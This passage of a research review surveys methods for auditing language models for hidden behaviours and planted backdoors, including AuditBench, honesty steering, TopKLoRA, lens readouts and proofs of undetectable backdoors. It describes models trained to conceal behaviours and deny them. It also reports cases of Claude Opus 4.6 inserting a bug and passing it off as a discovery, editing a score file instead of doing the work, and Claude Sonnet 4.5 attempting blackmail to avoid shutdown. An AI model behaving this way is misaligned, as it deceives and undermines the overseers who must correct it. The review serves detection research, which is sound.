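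Most of these behaviours have no trigger. Some models always flatter the user, promote themselves or try to form an emotional bond. Others defend the dignity of inanimate objects, defer to users who are wrong, or favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. A few behaviours depend on a condition, which makes them the closest to a backdoor. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the task looks like generating synthetic training data.

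Half of the models learned from demonstrations. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude act it out in 3,000 conversations, which they mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4. During an audit, every model's system prompt contains the name PRISM-4. For the models trained on documents, the name works a little like a trigger that the investigator doesn't have to find.

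Many of the models confessed when asked about their behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They collected conversations in which a model confessed and had another model rewrite the answers to remove the confession. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning, and the rest with KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid. They also trained both groups on more demonstrations of the behaviour so that the models would keep it. KTO reduced confessions more than supervised fine-tuning did. Models that had first learned the behaviour from documents still confessed more readily than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

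The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it can only chat with the model and set the system prompt, and in each test it gets one extra tool. At the end of each run it writes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if a language model judges that any of them is right. The investigator did 16 runs with each tool on every model.

With only the default tools, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success varied widely by behaviour. It identified the model that cares about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but the one that defers to users in only 17. Among the models trained without KTO, it succeeded in 40.2% of runs with those trained on documents and 33.5% with those trained on demonstrations. The two KTO groups averaged about 34%.

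Five of the extra tools use the model's activations: the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how much these tools changed the success rate from the default, on average.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Without KTO | With KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
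| Demonstrations | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

The activation tools were therefore useful mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. In the hardest group, trained with demonstrations and KTO, 9 of the 12 extra tools made the agent worse, and none improved it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all from the groups without KTO, which may have contributed to the difference.

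### Why the logit lens did not help

The logit lens did not help much in any of the four groups. The tool applies the lens at layer 50 of 80 while the model processes 50 fixed, general questions, then gives the agent the positions where the readout differs most from the model's final prediction.

This is a weak test of lenses in general. The tool never compares the model with the original Llama, although subtracting the base model made faint traces readable in the model-diffing studies. Its filter selects positions where the readout differs greatly from the final prediction, which could include positions where the lens is merely inaccurate and the readout is meaningless. A general question may not bring out a behaviour that appears only when, for example, the model writes reward functions. AuditBench also did not test the J-lens or the J++-lens.

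The agent sometimes failed to identify a model's behaviour even when it had relevant evidence. One model hardcodes the answers to test cases when it can't solve a programming problem. For this model, the sparse autoencoder brought up features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. The same tool helped with another model, which expresses scepticism of AI regulation. After seeing features about AI governance, the agent identified that behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. Activation oracles raised this to 14 of 16.

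The best tools didn't use activations. In one of them, another model writes many openings for unformatted text, and the suspect model continues them. This tool succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, and in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, probably because those models had learned from such text.

The most interesting result for conditional behaviours comes from the model that praises Anthropic researchers. The default agent rarely identified this behaviour, and no activation tool helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs for the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 for the version trained on demonstrations, both without KTO. The model's output revealed the condition in its training data, much as the output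 of backdoored models does when Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner samples from them.

### How far the benchmark's results hold

The success rates don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score if the tenth is right. An agent that reported flattery and secret loyalties in clean models would do no worse on this benchmark.

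Some of the models may also barely show their behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller versions that Sheshadri and colleagues trained from Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find. The main results come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model.

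Which training method makes auditing hardest also depends on the detection method. *WaXup* (2026) trains a model to report hidden behaviours and tests this on the Qwen versions. The gain was largest on models that had learned from demonstrations, at 5.1 percentage points without KTO and 7.3 with it. It was 3.7 points on models trained on documents without KTO, the group on which AuditBench's activation tools helped most.

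### Steering towards honesty

The worst tool in AuditBench was a steering vector meant to make the model more honest. Sheshadri and colleagues computed it for each model from one pair of responses, one honest and one deceptive, and added it to every token at layer 40. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

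This one tool also pulls down the average for activation tools. On the models trained on documents without KTO, it scored roughly 29%, about 11 points below the default, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The second steering tool was among the best of those four, beating the default on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Its vector comes from the difference between answer openings that tend to draw out a confession and neutral openings.

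Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got much better results from honesty steering. They took a direction from the original Llama with a classifier trained on honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the model has made a specific mistake and the affected user asks about it. Instead of pushing every token equally, they steer only the tokens that the classifier places on the dishonest side:

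$$h' = \begin{cases} h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v & \text{if } \rho < m \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here ρ is the activation's component along the honesty direction v̂, m is the boundary between dishonest and honest, and s is a target on the honest side. If m is 2 and s is 6, a token at −1 or 1.9 moves to 6, and a token at 3 does not move. A second version moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary. At its basic setting, it would reflect −1 to 5 but 1.9 only to 2.1.

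With these two versions as the steering tool, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91% of runs. Herbster and colleagues report 35 to 39% for the original honesty tool on the same models and 42 to 44% for an agent without steering. This large improvement shows that a direction from the original model can still work after fine-tuning, so an investigator wouldn't need to compute a new one for each suspect model.

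However, the test covered only the two groups of models trained on documents, which had learned explicit descriptions of their own behaviour. A model trained on demonstrations may have learned less about its behaviour that it could confess. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new steering method and the new scenarios, but the result doesn't separate their contributions. It also doesn't show how often the steered models confess to something false, which was the problem with the first tool. Steering an unmodified Llama in the same way would show this.

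Steering also reduces the model's abilities. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.8% with the fixed target and to 78.9% with the proportional version. This matters less in an audit than in a deployed product, as long as the answers remain coherent. It is still unknown whether honesty steering would make a sleeper agent reveal its trigger, since the models tested learned to deny a behaviour they show fairly openly.

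### Sparse fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes its own model on data it doesn't fully trust can choose a training method that makes a backdoor easier to isolate. Masiak and colleagues propose one, called TopKLoRA. An ordinary LoRA adapter first turns its input x into r intermediate values, Ax, known as latents. These have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix M,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA),$$

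so very different sets of latents give exactly the same model. TopKLoRA sets negative latents to zero and keeps only the k largest at each token:

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big).$$

With r = 64 and k = 8, each token uses at most eight of an adapter's 64 latents. The latents can no longer be mixed freely, and each one acts as a steering vector that the adapter adds only when the input matches a certain pattern.

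To find the latents responsible for a backdoor, Masiak and colleagues rank them by how much they contribute to the difference between triggered and clean prompts. They then look for the smallest group from the top of the ranking that stops the payload on every test prompt when removed and preserves it when only those latents are kept. The table gives the median results for Gemma 2 2B. The last two columns show how much of the adapter's improvement in following instructions survives after removing the group, where 1 means all of it.

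| Layers with adapters | Share of latents, ordinary LoRA | Share of latents, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, ordinary LoRA | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Sparse fine-tuning makes the backdoor easier to isolate. With adapters in nine layers, removing the backdoor from an ordinary LoRA model also destroys most of what the model learned from the harmless examples, while a sparse TopKLoRA model keeps nearly all of it. The advantage is smaller with adapters in every layer, because ordinary LoRA models usually keep what they learned too. With an adapter in one layer of this model, neither method works well.

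The groups from TopKLoRA are also more specific. In five of the six combinations of model and placement in the main comparison, removing the same number of random latents left the attack success rate at 92% or higher. With ordinary LoRA, removing a random set usually stopped the backdoor too, because the set included most of the adapter.

Masiak and colleagues tested the search on models whose backdoor they had confined, during training, to the first 8 of the 64 latents in each adapter. A median of 98% of the latents the search returned were among these 8, compared with 12.5% by chance. When they confined the backdoor to the first two latents, the share was 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance, but removing the latents the search returned still stopped the backdoor. Several different groups of latents seem able to produce the same payload, so the search doesn't necessarily return the ones where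 the backdoor was planted.

TopKLoRA is more suited to removing a known backdoor than to detecting an unknown one. The ranking needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, and the tests covered only fixed tags in models with up to 7 billion parameters. It also can't help with a model that somebody else trained by another method. A possible next step is to decode each latent's steering vector with a lens, which requires no trigger, but Masiak and colleagues did not study what individual latents mean.

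## Do results on planted backdoors carry over to hidden behaviour that arose on its own?

Most of the models in these experiments misbehave because a researcher trained them to. Developers also worry about hidden behaviour that nobody intended. In reward hacking, for example, a model learns during reinforcement learning to score well by exploiting flaws in the grading. If it learns to fake results only when nobody is likely to check, it has something very like a backdoor, but no one chose the trigger or the payload.

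One reason to expect detection methods to carry over is that any conditional behaviour, planted or not, requires the model to detect the condition, carry that information to the positions where it writes the answer, and change the answer. Because the model computes its answer from its activations, the activations on a prompt that triggers the behaviour must differ somehow from those on a prompt that doesn't.

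But this shows only that a difference exists. That difference could be spread over many directions, match no single word, or appear only in the last layers. Whether the results carry over depends on whether unplanned behaviour leaves a difference as strong and simple as a planted backdoor does.

### Does planting exaggerate the signal?

Training data for a backdoor often contains matched examples that differ only in the trigger but have completely different answers. This rewards the model for representing "trigger present" as one strong, all-or-nothing signal. An unplanned behaviour would more likely depend on several vague cues at once.

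The backdoor signal in Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent was strong enough that even some random directions picked it up. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal's prominence "may at least partly be due to the backdoor insertion process" and leave open whether naturally deceptive models would have such a signal.

Planting can also make a model harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Different training methods had planted one of three harmless quirks in each version. The logit lens recovered the quirk better in versions that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Its success correlated with MMLU scores (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). The training method could affect both the abilities and the readouts, so this doesn't prove that damage to the model caused the poor readouts.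 Still, a lens that fails on a damaged model organism might do better on a competent model with an unplanned behaviour.

### Censorship in released models

Some Chinese models give false or evasive answers about politically sensitive topics. Their developers trained them to do this, but not as a test for detection methods.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports results for eight planted backdoors and two models whose hidden behaviour was not planted. In both cases, it compares the suspect model with a clean model trained to copy the suspect's activations. Triggered prompts for the planted backdoors scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Politically sensitive prompts scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for DeepSeek-7B.

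The signal is weaker for both released models than for the planted backdoors, though Qwen's is not far below the weakest of them. The gap may also have a cause other than planting, because censorship covers a broad subject and the ordinary chat prompts used to train the clean copy may have touched on it. If so, the copy would have learned the censored behaviour too, which would lower the score.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues had more success with linear probes in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). They gave two Qwen3 models 90 questions that tend to draw false answers. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected the false answers about as well as the models did when asked to judge their own answers. The models' judgements were nearly as good as an uncensored model's.

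Anthropic's sleeper agent, by contrast, did no better than chance when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. But its task was different from that of the Qwen models, which judged a finished answer that already contained the false statement. The sleeper agent's admissions were tested on whether they distinguished the prompts that would lead to insecure code.

Casademunt and colleagues also steered the models towards honesty, but other methods raised the share of truthful answers more reliably. These included giving the models examples of truthful answers and letting them continue plain text outside the chat format. No method eliminated the false answers.

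### Models that learned to cheat

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the Llama model in the Diff Mining test. The model they tested exploits supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and hides that it is doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words of the readouts at the start of its answers, most often on prompts that elicit the behaviour, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, but also on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither word in the model with it.

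A second model came closer to unplanned behaviour. It was first trained on documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it often cheated. It also became misaligned in broader ways that nobody had trained directly. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made its answers begin with "I", and looked for words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fake" in the top ten of the J-lens readouts. These words appeared often in this model's readouts and almost never in a baseline model's. On prompts unrelated to coding, the J-lens showed no such signal.

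In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the words were already common after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and later safety training made them somewhat less so. The paper describes the words as evidence of a malicious goal, but part of the signal may therefore be an association learned from text about cheating. A model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone would be a better test. The same problem affects "reward" and "bias", since any training text about biased reward models would probably contain both words.

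### Unplanned misbehaviour in production models

The most direct evidence comes from models that nobody trained to misbehave. In one audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" in the J-lens readout as the model wrote that it would "add" the bug, before it had written anything about deception. In another audit, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that the scores measured, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values. These cases show that a lens can detect misbehaviour that nobody planted, but they are individual transcripts, so they don't show how often it would miss misbehaviour or raise a false alarm.

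In one transcript that resembles the language-switching backdoors, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. Natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, indicated that the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no specifically Russian words at those early positions. An auditing agent with the J-lens scored 6.0 out of 10 on this transcript, and one with the autoencoders scored 9.9. The two agents did about equally well on four of the six transcripts tested. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoders because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used them.

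Removing directions from the activations can also bring out unplanned behaviour. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but it never tried to in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it tried in 13 of 180 runs. They compared these runs only with runs in which they removed nothing. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would show whether general disruption caused some of the attempts.

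### When the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it

Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write § when it recognises a test. The payload is artificial, but the trigger is largely natural because it relies on cues that the original model already recognised. They first trained the model on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models called X100 that use the character this way. They then trained it on examples of its own reasoning from which they had removed any mention of tests or the character. In most experiments, a system prompt identifies the model as an X100.

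The researchers used activations at 11 earlier positions to try to predict whether the § would appear. The table gives AUROCs at the last position before the model starts its reasoning, where the methods generally worked best. The J-lens scores use words about evaluation and deployment.

| Prompts | J-lens, best word groups | J-lens, Anthropic's word score | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
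|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Even the best J-lens result is too weak for a reliable monitor, and it is probably inflated because it is the best of 22 versions. The BBH results are also hard to interpret because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the § with an AUROC of 0.973.

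Gurnee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.853 for a J-lens score of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. But that figure measures how well the score predicted the verdicts of natural-language autoencoders, which read the same model's activations, not how well it predicted the model's behaviour.

The § may not indicate quite the same thing as the word groups. The model writes it on 99.7% of MMLU questions but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, although both are tests. The model seems to write § mostly when a prompt looks like an exam question, and it might recognise such a question without words such as "evaluation" appearing in its middle layers.

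Steering worked better than reading. One direction, built from prompts that openly state whether the model is being tested, had a median AUROC of 0.485 as a probe, no better than chance. Yet steering along it towards evaluation raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. Rejecting directions that fail as probes would have excluded this one.

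### Backdoors that are undetectable in principle

One proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to any model so that no practical test can detect it from the model's answers alone. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An investigator without the key therefore has no practical way to find an input on which the model differs from a clean one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It doesn't rule out finding the signature check by reading the model's weights.

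Under a stronger guarantee, a backdoor stays hidden even from investigators who can see every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this guarantee for one simple kind of model, assuming that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to neural networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but its inner workings stay hidden. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says such constructions remain far from practical, and studies a still stronger guarantee that would hold even against an investigator with unlimited computing power.

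These proofs mean that no scanner can guarantee that a model from an untrusted source is clean if the attacker might have used such a construction. But they don't show how often a scanner misses backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use cryptography to hide them. No attacker has used a secret key to hide unplanned behaviour either, so its detection rate has to be measured in experiments.

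Flagging a triggered prompt can be easier than certifying a model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game in which an attacker starts with a yes/no function, receives a random input as the trigger, and changes the function there and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

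$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given type can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. If d is one million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, dε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always succeeds. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, dε is 1,000 and the guarantee is no better than a coin toss. The defender works by learning the function's normal behaviour from other inputs, so a rare trigger is easier to catch because it spoils fewer of them.

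Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with realistic computing power can efficiently detect backdoors in small decision trees but, under cryptographic assumptions, not in general circuits. Defence depends on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the backdoored and clean cases impossible to tell apart. Unplanned behaviour doesn't fit either setting well, since its trigger is neither random nor chosen by an attacker.

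### What a better test would look like

A more realistic test of planted backdoors would use far less poisoned data. Triggered examples made up about 5% of the training data for the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, and between 20% and 50% for those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. Testing shares of 1% and 0.1% would show how quickly the signal fades as the share falls.

It would also help to check that the models still behave normally apart from the backdoor. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging a model organism's weights with those of the original model, which restores much of its normal behaviour. But averaging shrinks the weight difference without changing its directions, so a lens applied to those directions would give the same readout, and the more realistic model would be no harder for that method.

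To produce unplanned behaviour, researchers should train the model with reinforcement learning and give it no documents or demonstrations of cheating. They could use coding tasks with a grader that fails to run the tests in one type of project. Some models would probably learn to cheat only in those projects. A control model could train on the same tasks with a working grader.

The investigators should receive both kinds of model without being told which is which, what the payload might be, or whether there is one. They should lose points for false reports. The researchers might not know at first what the models had learned either, so they would have to test each model on many more prompts than the investigators could use.
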